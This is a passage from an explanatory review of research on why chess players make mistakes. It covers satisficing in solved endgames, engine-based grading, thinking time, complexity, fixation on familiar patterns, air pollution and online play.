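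The estimate also depends on the sample. Drawing moves have no depth, so the researchers could hold the depths of all the alternatives fixed only in positions without drawing moves. In those positions, the effect per move of depth was still clear but less than a third as large.

Width had a smaller effect. Among winning moves of equal depth, each extra reply for the opponent lowered the chance that the player chose the move by about a third of a point, or 1.7 points per standard deviation. (The paper's text gives 3.9 points, which does not match the coefficient in its own table.)

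For losing moves, the effect of depth was reversed. Players chose any given losing move only about 0.5% of the time, but the chance was about 0.2 percentage points higher for a losing move one standard deviation deeper. Bad moves are more tempting when they take longer to refute. Anderson and colleagues similarly found that, when only one move is correct, players err more often if the wrong moves are hard to punish.

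Skill made a visible difference mainly in hard positions. In their working paper, Salant and Spenkuch compared players who hold official titles with the experienced amateurs who make up most of the sample. The two groups made mistakes at nearly the same rate when the quickest win took fewer than about 30 moves, but titled players made clearly fewer when it took longer. Averaged over positions of the same composition and depth, the error rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for titled players and 1.1 points lower for grandmasters, against a mean of 6.0%. The larger gap in harder positions is compatible with Anderson and colleagues' data, in which rating had a constant proportional effect on errors, because a proportional reduction is hard to see where almost nobody errs.

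### The test of maximising

In the direct test, players chose the other winning moves more often when one winning move was more complex, as satisficing predicts. Salant and Spenkuch repeated the test where maximising seemed most likely, in positions with ten or fewer legal moves and in games that gave each player at least 25 minutes. They also repeated it in positions without drawing moves, in positions where every win was long, and with the simplest winning move left out. The effect had the same sign every time, with either measure of complexity.

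An average could hide a mixture of satisficers and maximisers, so the researchers ran the test separately for each of the 61,337 players who had made at least a thousand of the decisions. By either measure, at least 97% of these players had an estimate with the sign that satisficing predicts. For more than 80%, the test rejected maximising at the 5% significance level. In a much smaller set of tournament games, 16 of 20 estimates were statistically significant and agreed with the Lichess results, and the other four were inconclusive.

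These results rule out maximisers whose impressions of complex moves are noisier but right on average. But a player who looks at every move and marks down the ones she cannot calculate to the end would still look like a satisficer in these data. She would prefer the simple win to the complicated one, and she would turn to the other winning moves when one became more complex. Marking down moves one cannot verify is sensible, and many chess players would probably say they do it. The evidence that players avoid complicated good moves therefore seems considerably stronger than the evidence about how many moves they examine.

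*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how many moves players consider. In the study, 92 German chess players saw four positions. For each one, they had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and up to four minutes to choose the best. They came up with 2.2 moves on average, though the positions had many more legal moves. An earlier study of 34 players with the same positions found an average of about three. These results suggest that players probably don't consider every legal move, although they may have considered some they didn't write down, and four positions are a very small sample.

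The players ended up choosing their first-named move in only 37% of cases. A strict satisficer would have stopped at the first acceptable move, though the procedure encouraged the players to reconsider. The stronger players also listed more moves, although Raab and colleagues had expected them to list fewer.

### The preference for quick wins

Depth may not be a good measure of difficulty. Players may know that several moves win and choose the fastest, either because they prefer quick wins or because it is prudent. In half of the decisions the player had 22 seconds or less on the clock, and a win that takes another thirty moves may not be worth much to someone about to run out of time. Depth would then lower a move's real value to the player, and the results would be weak evidence about errors of judgment.

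Salant and Spenkuch have two answers. They reran the tests on positions in which every winning move was more than 50 moves from mate, where players could hardly rank the wins by length, and the pattern held. They also compared winning moves of equal depth that differed in width. Depth is calculated as if the losing side always finds the longest defence, but real opponents are more likely to pick a reply that loses faster when they have more replies to choose from. At equal depth, games were slightly shorter after wider moves. A player who wanted to finish quickly should therefore have preferred wide moves, but players chose them less often.

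The second answer is clever and mostly convincing, but it relies on width alone, and the classification experiment's support for width was less certain. Difficulty seems to account for some of the effect of depth, and a preference for quick wins may account for some of the rest. If so, the 13.9 points are an upper estimate of the effect of difficulty.

We don't need either answer to explain the errors. A preference for speed cannot account for the 6% of decisions that gave up a win, because a player who only wanted to win quickly would never choose a drawing or losing move over a winning one.

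### Which count of options matters

Psychologists have argued since about 2000 that people choose worse when they have more options, an idea known as choice overload. Raab and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which more options sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Chess is a good place to test this because researchers can count the options and know which are good.

In the Lichess data, players made fewer mistakes when they had more legal moves. This is mostly because positions with many legal moves tend to have a larger share of winning ones. Salant and Spenkuch separated the two in their working paper by estimating what happens to the error rate when one more move of a given kind is available:

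| Change to the position | Change in the error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One more winning move | −0.28 |
| One more losing move | +0.25 |
| One more drawing move | +0.81 |
| One more move, with the shares of all three kinds unchanged | −0.02 |

The last row is the test of choice overload, and it shows no harm from having more options. A possible exception is positions with more than thirty legal moves, about 15% of the sample, where players did somewhat worse relative to the error rate of a random mover. That comparison does not control for the mix of moves.

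In Anderson and colleagues' data, errors increase with the number of legal moves in positions with only one sound move. Blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders, accounts for this increase, rather than choice overload. It rises from 0.90 with 10 legal moves to 0.95 with 20.

Satisficing gives a reason why the share should matter and the number should not. Suppose a sound move looks acceptable with probability *g* and an error with probability *e*, and the player has many moves to go through. She examines them in random order and plays the first that looks acceptable. With blunder potential β, the chance that this move is an error is

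β*e* / (β*e* + (1 − β)*g*).

The formula does not include the number of moves. Dividing the top and bottom by *e* and writing *c* for *g*/*e* gives β / (β + *c*(1 − β)), the formula that Anderson and colleagues fitted to their data. On this reading, their *c* of about 15 for amateurs means that a sound move is about 15 times as likely as an error to look good enough.

Option complexity then enters through *c*, because sound moves that are hard to evaluate have a lower *g* and errors that are hard to see through have a higher *e*. If half the moves are errors, an amateur with *c* = 15 errs 6.3% of the time. If the sound moves became half as likely to look acceptable, *c* would fall to 7.5 and the error rate would rise to 11.8%, with the same blunder potential. This simplifies by assuming that all sound moves in a position have the same *g*, but it shows how two positions with the same numbers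 of sound moves and errors can have quite different error rates.

So an error predictor gains little from the total number of options. It should use the share that are bad, give more weight to bad options that are nearly good, and account for how hard the easiest good option is to recognise. The working paper proposes a similar index, which subtracts the number of best options from a weighted count of the inferior ones, with larger weights for options closer in value to the best. The chess data support the weights, since an extra drawing move did about three times as much harm as an extra losing move. The subtraction fits the data less well, because doubling the number of options of every kind doubles the index but would hardly change the error rate. A version based on shares would probably predict better.

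Outside chess, Salant and Spenkuch suggest measuring an option's complexity by the number of parts a person has to evaluate, such as the conditional clauses in a contract. They cite a laboratory experiment in which people were more likely to pick an inferior health insurance plan when it contained more contingencies, much as chess players are more likely to pick a losing move when its refutation is long. Before using such a measure, they recommend running an experiment, as they did for depth and width, to check that people find higher-scoring options harder to judge.

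## Whole games graded by an engine

Most chess decisions come long before only seven pieces remain, so researchers who study whole games have to grade the moves with an engine. Error is then a matter of degree, since a move can be 5 or 500 centipawns worse than the best one. The score also depends on how far ahead the engine searches.

### From centipawns to winning chances

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who builds statistical models of chess players' decisions, converts engine scores into expected results. According to Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, the average result that players achieve from positions with a given score follows an almost perfect logistic curve:

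expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*av*))

Here a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, *v* is the engine's score in pawns for the player to move, and *a* depends on the engine's scale. The table uses *a* = 0.4, chosen only for illustration, to show how much a loss of 100 centipawns lowers the expected score.

| Score before the move | Score after it | Expected result before | Expected result after | Loss (percentage points) |
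|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 50.0% | 40.1% | 9.9 |
| +5 | +4 | 88.1% | 83.2% | 4.9 |
| +12 | +11 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 0.4 |

*Playing Dumb* counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's expected result by more than 10 percentage points. By that rule, a player in a level game has to lose about 101 centipawns to blunder, and a player who is five pawns up has to lose about 182. Researchers often call the expected result a winning probability, but an expected result of 40% could also mean 20% wins and 40% draws.

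The curve comes from games between people, so it already includes their mistakes. It shifts sideways when one player has a much higher rating than the other. With a given score, a player also does 2 to 3 percentage points worse when it is their turn to move than when it is the opponent's. Regan found no such gap in games between computers. He thinks the gap exists because the player to move has the first chance to make a decisive blunder.

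Even after conversion, two moves that lead to the same result may have different scores. Suppose a position is a draw with perfect play, and an engine scores one move at +0.6 and another at +0.1. The formula above rates the second move about 5 points worse, though both preserve the draw. The first move may offer better chances against a human opponent, so the converted score can be a fair estimate of practical prospects and still be wrong about whether the player made an error.

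### Flaws that appear only at greater depth

An engine searches in rounds, looking one move further ahead each time and revising its scores. Search depth is the number of moves it looks ahead, counting each side's moves separately. A move that looks good at one depth can look bad at the next.

Regan gives an example from the 2008 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik captured with his knight on move 29 against Viswanathan Anand. At low depths, Stockfish scored the capture as bad for Kramnik because Anand's queen could take the knight. From depth 9 to depth 14 the score was in Kramnik's favour, because his rook could then attack the queen and a knight behind it, and he would come out a pawn ahead. At depth 15 the score turned against him again, because the search had reached a knight move by Anand, five turns after the capture, that offers the knight in order to get a pawn through.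 Kramnik had not seen this move, and he resigned when Anand played it.

Regan's student Tamal Biswas estimates where a player stopped looking from the last depth at which the mistaken move still looked best, which here is 14. He and Regan call this the depth of satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term. Regan had first tried a model in which each player has a habitual depth that varies at random from move to move, but it fitted the data badly. He now thinks depth is "not primarily a human property", and that features of the position influence how far people look before they are satisfied. Kramnik's line looked good for six depths in a row, which gave him little reason to look further.

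Some good moves, by contrast, look poor until the search is deep. Biswas measured how much the score of the best move rises as the search deepens. Players rated around 2700 found the best move about 70% of the time when its score rose very little, and about 30% when its score rose a lot. This is a large difference among players of almost equal skill, and an engine can compute the feature behind it without any information about the player.

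Regan and Biswas also studied errors across the whole range of ratings, using 1.08 million moves from more than 17,500 tournament games played between 2010 and 2014. They took the mistakes whose scores fall as the search deepens and compared their average score at each depth with that of the best moves. The mistakes score higher at low depths, but the two averages cross at some greater depth. This crossing is partly a result of how the moves were selected. But the crossing depth also rises steadily with rating, from close to zero for novices to barely above 10 for the best players, and the selection doesn't force that rise. Stronger players' mistakes therefore take a deeper search to expose. The averages also cross at a lower depth in turns 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than in turns 9 to 25.

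The depth at which an engine finds a flaw is better read as a scale of how well hidden the flaw is than as the number of moves ahead a person would have to think. An engine searching to depth 10 examines a huge number of lines, while a person thinking ten moves ahead examines a few.

In Regan (2024), in *Time and Difficulty*, the same idea is part of a model that gives every legal move a probability. If the best move has probability *p*₁, a move that is worse by δ has probability

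*p*₁ raised to the power exp(((δ − *h*ρ)/*s*)^*c*).

The parameters *s*, *c* and *h* come from the player's rating. Roughly, *s* reflects how well the player notices small differences between moves, and *c* how reliably she avoids large errors. The term ρ depends on the move's scores at lower depths, and *h* sets how much weight those scores get. If the best move has a 50% chance of being played and the expression ((δ − *h*ρ)/*s*)^*c* equals 1 for some inferior move, that move has a probability of 0.5 to the power 2.72, or 15%. Another move with the same centipawn loss, but with early scores attractive enough to halve the expression, would have a probability of 32%.

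### Professional games, move by move

Regan and Biswas use players' moves to infer how far ahead they looked. Tournament clocks record effort more directly. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed about 217,000 moves from nearly 3,700 games played in person between 2014 and 2017, all by players rated 2500 or higher. The games were classical (at least two hours per player), rapid (typically 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move) or blitz (typically three minutes plus 2 seconds per move). The researchers dropped each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory.

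They graded the moves with Stockfish 17 at a depth of 22. The main outcome was whether the player chose the engine's best move. Besides the time spent on each move, they measured:

- computational complexity, as the number of positions the engine had to examine to reach depth 22
- the evaluation gap, as the difference in score between the best move and the second-best
- time pressure, as the minutes left on the player's clock.

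They compared moves made by the same player in the same game, so neither the player's strength nor the opponent's style can explain the results. They also adjusted for the move number and whether the player was ahead or behind. The table gives the change in the chance of playing the best move, in percentage points. The figures for complexity and the evaluation gap are converted from the paper's logarithmic scales.

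| Difference between moves | Classical | Rapid | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more minute of thought, before the three controls | −2.3 | −13.4 | −66.6 |
| One more minute of thought, after the three controls | −1.8 | −10.8 | −55.0 |
| Twice as many positions for the engine to examine | −2.0 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| Evaluation gap of one pawn instead of none | +13.7 | +12.1 | +10.5 |
| One more minute left on the clock | +0.1 | +0.6 | +2.2 |

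Players did better when the position was simpler, when the best move stood out and when they had more time left. In every format, they did worse on moves they thought about longer. An extra 10 seconds on a blitz move went with a drop of about 9 points, as did an extra five minutes on a classical move. Players found the best move 56.5% of the time in an earlier sample of 80,359 classical moves, described in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022).

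Controlling for complexity, gap and clock removed only about a fifth of the association between long thought and worse moves. The researchers also sorted the moves of each format into ten equal groups by thinking time. The chance of playing the best move fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, so a few instant, obvious moves cannot be the cause. The drop was similar in all three formats. Leaving out replies to captures and checks did not change the result. Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in three-minute amateur endgames, so it holds from online amateurs to grandmasters with hours to think.

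The figures for the evaluation gap are harder to interpret, because "did not play the best move" is a loose definition of error. If the two best moves are almost equal, a player who picks the second loses almost nothing, and the chance of picking the first is close to a coin toss. A large gap raises that chance almost automatically. The 2022 version also measured quality by how many pawns each move lost, using a logarithm to reduce the weight of very large losses. By that measure, a wider gap went with slightly worse play. Players found a standout move more often, but they lost more when they missed it. Predicting errors from the gap therefore requires deciding whether to predict how often they occur or how large they are.

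Longer thinking time still goes with larger errors on this measure, but the link looks smaller. In classical games, an extra minute of thought was associated with a further loss of about one centipawn, for a move that otherwise lost little. On the illustrative curve above, that loss lowers the expected result in a level game by about 0.1 percentage points. Thinking time helps predict error, but most slow moves by professionals are still good.

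The effect of remaining time is the least certain of the three. In the 2022 sample, players with more time left were slightly less likely to play the best move, by 0.19 points per minute. Among moves with equal thinking time, they were slightly more likely to play it, by 0.06 points per minute. Sunde and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of a larger time budget, perhaps through less stress. But the moves being compared may also differ in difficulty. A player who spends one minute on a move with an hour left probably finds it easy, while one who spends a minute with five minutes left probably finds it hard. Comparing the two would then make extra time look helpful even if it did nothing. Studies that impose a time limit avoid this problem.

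### Why slow moves are worse

In LMU's press release *Complex decisions* (2026), Sunde explains that, with measurable difficulty held constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". The data do not show that players should think less, because nobody knows what they would have chosen if they had stopped sooner, and it may well have been worse. The paper explains more carefully that players think longer and err more in positions that seem difficult to them, so long thought is a symptom of the difficulty.

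Sequential-evidence models show how this can happen. The best known is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for quick, simple choices. A person deciding between two options takes in a stream of noisy evidence and keeps a running total. She makes her choice when the total favours one option by a fixed amount *b*. If the evidence favours the better option at an average rate δ, and the noise has size α, the chance that she chooses correctly is

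1 / (1 + e^(−2δ*b*/α²)).

If *b* and α are both 1, she is right 98% of the time on an easy problem with δ = 2 and takes 0.48 units of time on average. On a hard one with δ = 0.5, she is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units. In this simple version, if she faced the same problem repeatedly, her quick answers would be right exactly as often as her slow ones. But a researcher who pooled the easy and hard problems would find that slow decisions were right less often.

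More thought brings more evidence, which by itself should improve the choice. But according to Sunde and colleagues, two kinds of selection work against this effect. People stop thinking early when the evidence is strong or when they understood the position well from the start, so the slow decisions are mostly those where neither was true.

The researchers consider their results inconsistent with the standard model because the association remained after they controlled for difficulty. They prefer a version by the economists Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki, in which the person does not know in advance how far apart the options are. If she has thought for a long time without reaching a clear answer, she has reason to think that the options are close and that more thought is worth little, so she may settle for weaker evidence.

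This conclusion depends on how well the controls capture difficulty. If Stockfish's search effort is a poor measure of what people find hard, positions with the same measured complexity still differ in real difficulty, and the simple model could produce the same pattern. There is some evidence that it is a poor measure, because professionals played better when the move predicted by Maia, the program trained to imitate human players, was close to the engine's best, meaning that the best move was a natural one for people. The researchers also tried the number of legal moves, the depth at which the engine first settled on its best move, and how much its scores changed with depth. None of these substantially weakened the link between thinking time and quality.

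Which model is right hardly matters for predicting error. The time a person has already spent on a decision helps show how hard it is for her, in ways that a strong program's analysis of the position does not capture. Measuring this time requires no reference system, so it can be used in fields where nobody can compute the right answer. But an observer learns that a decision is slow only while the person is making it, and the time may mislead where people have reasons other than difficulty to go slowly.

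### An engine of human strength

A near-perfect engine marks an error when a grandmaster misses a deep combination, even though almost any player with limited powers of calculation would have missed it too. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020) tried to separate errors that come from limited calculation from those that come from being human.

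The researchers used 106,391 moves from classical games between players rated 2500 or higher, and two versions of Stockfish 8. The strong version searched to depth 21 and had a rating of about 3150. The restricted version searched to depth 12 and had a rating of about 2700, similar to the players'. For each position, the researchers recorded the human's move and the restricted engine's move, and graded both against the strong engine's best move.

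In one example, Black's best move would have left White ahead by 0.95 pawns. Black captured a pawn with his queen instead, and White's advantage grew to 1.14, a loss of 0.19 for Black. If the restricted engine had also taken the pawn, the difference between it and the human would be zero, and the error would count as one that any player of that strength could make. If the restricted engine had found the best move, the human would have done worse than it by 0.19. The human and the restricted engine did equally well on 60% of all moves.

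The clock, the length of the game and the feeling of being ahead do not affect a program that always searches to depth 12. If they are associated with a difference between the human and this restricted engine, the cause is more likely to be the human. The table gives changes, in percentage points, in the chance that the human did better or worse than the engine.

| Circumstance | Human did better | Human did worse |
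|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than half a pawn | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Behind by more than half a pawn | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Ten more seconds for the strong engine to search the position | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| One more minute spent on the move | +0.7 | +1.5 |

Complexity, measured by how long the strong engine took to search the position, made the humans do better than the restricted engine almost as often as it made them do worse. They were less predictable in complex positions, but hardly worse on balance. This suggests that much of the effect of complexity on error is common to all players with limited calculation, human or not. Time pressure and fatigue did tilt the balance against the humans, and so did long thought. (The paper's abstract associates faster decisions with more frequent deviations from the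 restricted engine, but its table shows the reverse.)

The largest effect, for players who are ahead, needs the most caution. A player with a clear advantage may deliberately choose a safe, simple move that the engine scores somewhat lower, with little effect on the expected result. Zegners and colleagues mention this possibility. The result for players who are behind also depends on the measure. Compared with level positions, they matched or beat the restricted engine more often, but their average performance measured in pawns lost was slightly worse.

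The restricted engine also has roughly the same rating as the human players but probably makes a different mix of errors, since a program that searches to depth 12 seldom misses a short tactical sequence and has no long-term plans. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the engine's peculiarities. The results were similar with a second engine, Komodo, which has a different style but also searches to a fixed depth. A program trained on human games, such as Maia, would be a closer match, but it would also reproduce the human habits that the researchers wanted to isolate.

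### Keeping or releasing the tension

People can also avoid errors by avoiding difficult positions. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compares 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between the engines Stockfish and Leela. Tension in chess means that pieces on both sides could capture each other but have not yet done so. To measure it, the researchers drew a network for each position, linking pieces to the enemy pieces they attack, the friendly pieces they defend and the contested empty squares they control. Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix, which reflects how many paths run through the network. If every piece and square in the network had four links, the value would be 4.

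Tension rose during the opening. It peaked higher in the human games than in the engine games, then fell faster. Grandmasters exchanged pieces sooner than the engines, which kept more pieces on the board and the position complicated for longer. Among human players on Lichess, total tension over a game rose almost linearly with rating. It was slightly higher in rapid games than in blitz, and higher still in top players' classical games.

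This is evidence about style, because Cerioli and colleagues did not count errors in tense and quiet positions. High tension is not in itself a mark of good play, since games of random moves had the highest tension. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people simplify because they cannot calculate accurately in crowded positions. This fits the finding that professionals choose worse moves as complexity grows.

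If the suggestion is right, it affects the interpretation of every study based on played games. Players who expect to go wrong in a complicated position will avoid it when they can, so the complicated positions in the records come disproportionately from players who felt able to handle them. The measured effect of complexity on error would then be smaller than the effect on players who could not avoid the position.

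## Experiments that change the conditions of a decision

A player who reaches a hard position after a long struggle is often tired and short of time. If she then makes a mistake, researchers cannot tell from the game record how much was due to the position and how much to fatigue and time pressure, because the same struggle produced all three. They can compare positions of equal difficulty, but only as far as they can measure difficulty. The link between long thought and bad moves in professional games suggests that engine-based measures of difficulty leave out part of what people find hard.

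An experimenter avoids this problem by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. If a coin toss decides who gets less time, the two groups face equally hard positions on average, even in ways that nobody can measure. Sometimes a chance event creates nearly the same conditions as an experiment, as when the wind turns and blows exhaust fumes towards a tournament hall. Knowing the cause of errors may not matter much for prediction, since a tired player in a hard position errs more often whatever the cause. It matters to anyone who hopes to prevent errors with longer time limits or cleaner air.

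### A familiar solution hides a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The same long method solved the first five. More than 80% then used it again on puzzles that also had a much shorter solution. When only the short method would work, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five puzzles. Psychologists call this fixation the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

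Chess players need no warm-up puzzles, because they have spent years learning standard patterns. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used the smothered mate, a pattern young players learn early, in which a player gives up the queen to block the enemy king's last escape square. Their first problem could be solved by a smothered mate in five moves or a less familiar mate in three. In a second version, they moved one bishop so that only the three-move mate worked.

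The 34 experts in this experiment first saw the version with two solutions. They had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the version with one solution. Another 24 players, who were much weaker, saw only the one-solution version.

| Players (average rating) | Found the three-move mate, smothered mate available | Found it, smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
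| Grandmasters (2554) | 100% | not tested |
| International masters (2443) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (2305) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (2129) | 0% | 100% |
| Amateurs (1895) | not tested | 63% |
| Amateurs (1677) | not tested | 13% |
| Amateurs (1506) | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, international masters did slightly worse than amateurs rated about 550 points lower who played without that distraction. Masters did about as well as amateurs rated about 630 points lower. But the groups were tiny, since the masters' 18% is two players out of 11 and the 13% is one amateur out of eight.

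The second experiment has firmer numbers. Bilalić and colleagues gave 36 other experts four tactical problems, with five minutes for each and the more natural instruction to find the best move. With the familiar solution present, grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. The three amateur groups scored 91%, 66% and 47% without the familiar solution. The familiar solution again lowered the experts' performance by the equivalent of about 600 rating points. Every expert who missed a best move found it once the familiar solution was removed.

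Those experts were seeing nearly the same position for a second time, which may have helped them. An earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma avoided this problem by showing two matched groups of six players one version each. The group with the familiar solution available chose the best solution 11% of the time, compared with 69% for the other group.

Most of these choices are not errors by the standard used for solved endings, since a mate in five wins as surely as a mate in three. The exception is one problem in the second experiment, in which the familiar move loses by force. Only 13% of the candidate masters found the right move there, although half of the weakest amateurs found it when the familiar move was unavailable. But in Sheridan and Reingold's *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), all of the experts and most of the novices avoided the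 familiar move when it was a blunder. The outcome presumably depends on how easily a player can see what is wrong with the familiar move.

Sheridan and Reingold also tracked the players' eyes. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the players who ended up choosing it kept looking at it. The experts who found the best move, which was in a different part of the board, gradually looked away from the familiar one. According to *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), a player's first idea keeps drawing her gaze towards information that supports it, even while she believes she is looking for alternatives.

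The players in the first experiment also stopped early. All of them looked for something better after spotting the smothered mate, but those who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. With that mate ruled out, international masters needed 23 seconds on average to find the shorter one, masters 44 and candidate masters 120, so the candidate masters stopped long before they would normally have found it. Bilalić and colleagues argue that lack of effort doesn't explain the failures, because the players who succeeded searched no longer than those who failed. But stronger players need less time, so the same short search can be enough for a grandmaster and far too little for a candidate master. Stopping this early looks a lot like satisficing, although the eye movements suggest that the weaker players would have spent part of any extra time on the same squares.

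Other experts badly underestimated the effect. The researchers showed 12 players with an average rating of 2231 both solutions to the first problem and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. For the four problems in the second experiment, they guessed 73% for candidate masters, but the true figure was 35%. People who already know the answer are apparently poor judges of how likely others are to miss it, so experts' hindsight may be an unreliable guide to where mistakes are likely.

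These experiments suggest that fixation does not explain the endings in which stronger players err more often than weaker ones. Among the experts, fixation always weakened as ratings rose. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the first problem to some players below candidate master, and all of them missed the shorter mate.

A player can also become fixated on rejecting a plan. The third experiment tested 12 specialists in one opening line. In the first position, a well-known plan works. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails, as all 12 knew. In the third, the bishop is still on that square, but other changes make the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it. The opponent's previous move may influence errors in real games in a similar way.

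### More time and less time

Professional chess players choose worse moves when they think longer, but their games don't show what they would have played if they had stopped sooner. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues measured this by asking chess players to think aloud over tactical problems, then using a chess program to score both the move each player first favoured and the move they finally chose. The final move was better on average for both experts and weaker players, on both easy and hard problems.

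Each comparison involves one player and one position, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The result is compatible with the finding that quick decisions are better, because people stop early mostly in easy positions. Slow moves can therefore be worse than quick ones even if every minute of thought helped.

The time limit of a game also changes how long people think, and a player cannot adjust it to suit the position. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* examines several matches in which a top grandmaster, Garry Kasparov, played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had far less time for each move than in a tournament, yet his performance rating was only slightly below his usual rating. This suggests he relied mostly on recognising patterns and needed little calculation. The size of the drop is uncertain, however, because in a later count that included more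 matches, the middle half of his performance ratings covered a range of about 200 points.

The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disputed this view of expertise by counting grandmasters' blunders, which they defined as moves that lost at least 1.5 pawns according to a chess program. They compared slow tournament games with rapid games and with blindfold games, in which the players cannot see the pieces. The rapid and blindfold games came from tournaments in Monaco between 1993 and 1998. Grandmasters blundered less often in slow games than in rapid or blindfold games, and the same was true for losses of three, six or nine pawns. So time for calculation prevents errors even among players who know the most patterns.

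Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference between rapid and blindfold play, which would mean that grandmasters play almost as well without seeing the board. However, analysis of the Monaco tournaments of 2002 to 2007 with the same method showed substantially more mistakes in blindfold games. The results may differ because newer programs detect more blunders.

A drug trial gives some indirect evidence on how thinking time affects play. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses an experiment in which Franke and colleagues gave amateur chess players either cognition-enhancing drugs or a placebo. The players on the drugs thought considerably longer over moves 11 to 25. Any improvement in their play seems to have come from the extra time, as the researchers did not attribute it to better memory, accuracy or planning. The trial is closer to an experiment on thinking time than most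 game records are, because the drugs changed how long people thought without changing the positions, though the researchers did not set out to vary thinking time.

### The air in the room

*Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making* (Künn, Palacios and Pestel, 2023) uses day-to-day changes in pollution as a natural experiment. Each spring from 2017 to 2019, a German chess club held a seven-round tournament on Monday evenings in the same church hall. The researchers put sensors in the hall to measure fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come mainly from traffic and industry outside. The same people therefore played in the same room at the same hour, but with different levels of pollution.

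The chess engine Stockfish graded 29,795 moves from 609 games by 121 players, leaving out the first 14 moves of each game. It marked 8% of the moves as meaningful errors, meaning clear strategic mistakes or blunders. An increase of 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points, or 26%. With about 24 graded moves per player per game, that is about half an extra error per player per game. However, air quality would hardly help predict whether the next move will be an error.

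The players had 110 minutes for their first 40 moves, and many were running out of time in moves 31 to 40. In those moves, the same increase in particles added 3.2 percentage points to an error rate of 11.3%. Künn and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the damage worse. The increase was larger in percentage points than in the game as a whole, but almost the same in proportion, at 28%. The size of errors supports their conclusion better, since it grew by 20% in moves 31 to 40 and by 11% overall. The extra errors in moves 31 to 40 came from the lower-rated player in each pairing, though this result is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.085) after a correction for testing several groups.

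The main threat to these conclusions is that the study's nearly 30,000 moves come from only 21 tournament days, and everyone in the hall breathed the same air on any given day. The model also adjusts for year, round, temperature, carbon dioxide, humidity and noise, which by a rough count leaves about seven days' worth of independent information. The particle level on the worst day was 70 micrograms, against an average of 27. That day accounts for about half of the variation in particle levels between the 21 days, and the paper's five main sensitivity checks do not include leaving it out. The researchers used a statistical method suited to small numbers of groups, which guards against overconfidence but does not make up for having so few days.

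Several other checks support the result. Readings from an outdoor station 3.8 kilometres away gave similar estimates. The association was strongest for pollution at the time of play and faded for readings many hours earlier or later. Stations in other large German cities mostly gave weaker estimates than the local one. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they all involve the same 21 evenings.

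A replication in the Bundesliga, Germany's top chess league, provides more persuasive support. It covers 102,755 moves by 473 players from 2003 to 2019. These players had an average rating of 2470, compared with 1685 in the club tournament. The researchers had only outdoor pollution readings, which covered a broader class of particles. An increase of 10 micrograms raised the error rate by 0.13 percentage points overall (about 5%) and by 0.36 points in moves 31 to 40 (about 9%). The effect is much smaller than in the club tournament, perhaps because stronger players cope better or because the first estimate was too high.

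Polluted days may also have heavy traffic, which could leave players stressed when they arrive. Künn and colleagues therefore predicted pollution in the Bundesliga data from wind direction alone and related the predicted levels to players' errors. A hall west of a factory gets dirtier air when the wind blows from the east, but wind direction has little to do with how the players' day has gone. The estimated effect of pollution was slightly larger than before, which makes stress from traffic an unlikely explanation.

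### Playing from home

In spring 2020 the pandemic forced top chess players to compete online. *Cognitive Performance in the Home Office* (Künn, Seel and Zegners, 2020) compares an online tournament that April and May between eight of the world's best players with the in-person world rapid championships of 2015 to 2019, in which most of the eight had played. Players had 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move in both settings. The data cover 27,267 moves from 441 games, 123 of them online.

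Playing online did not significantly change how often the players fell short of the engine's best move, but when they did, it was by 16.8% more on average. The researchers equate this with a drop of 219 rating points. They expect the real drop in playing strength to be smaller, partly because the analysis excludes opening moves, which players prepare in advance.

The 16.8% figure appears only after statistical adjustment. When the researchers compared the same players online and in person without controlling for the complexity of the position, the time left, the engine's score or the opponent's strength, they found no difference in error size. Some adjustment is reasonable, because the championships had more than a hundred participants and the eight often faced weaker opponents there. But the result depends on having chosen the right controls. The conversion into rating points is even less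 certain, because it relies on how the size of a player's errors changed as that player's own rating rose or fell, and elite ratings seldom change much.

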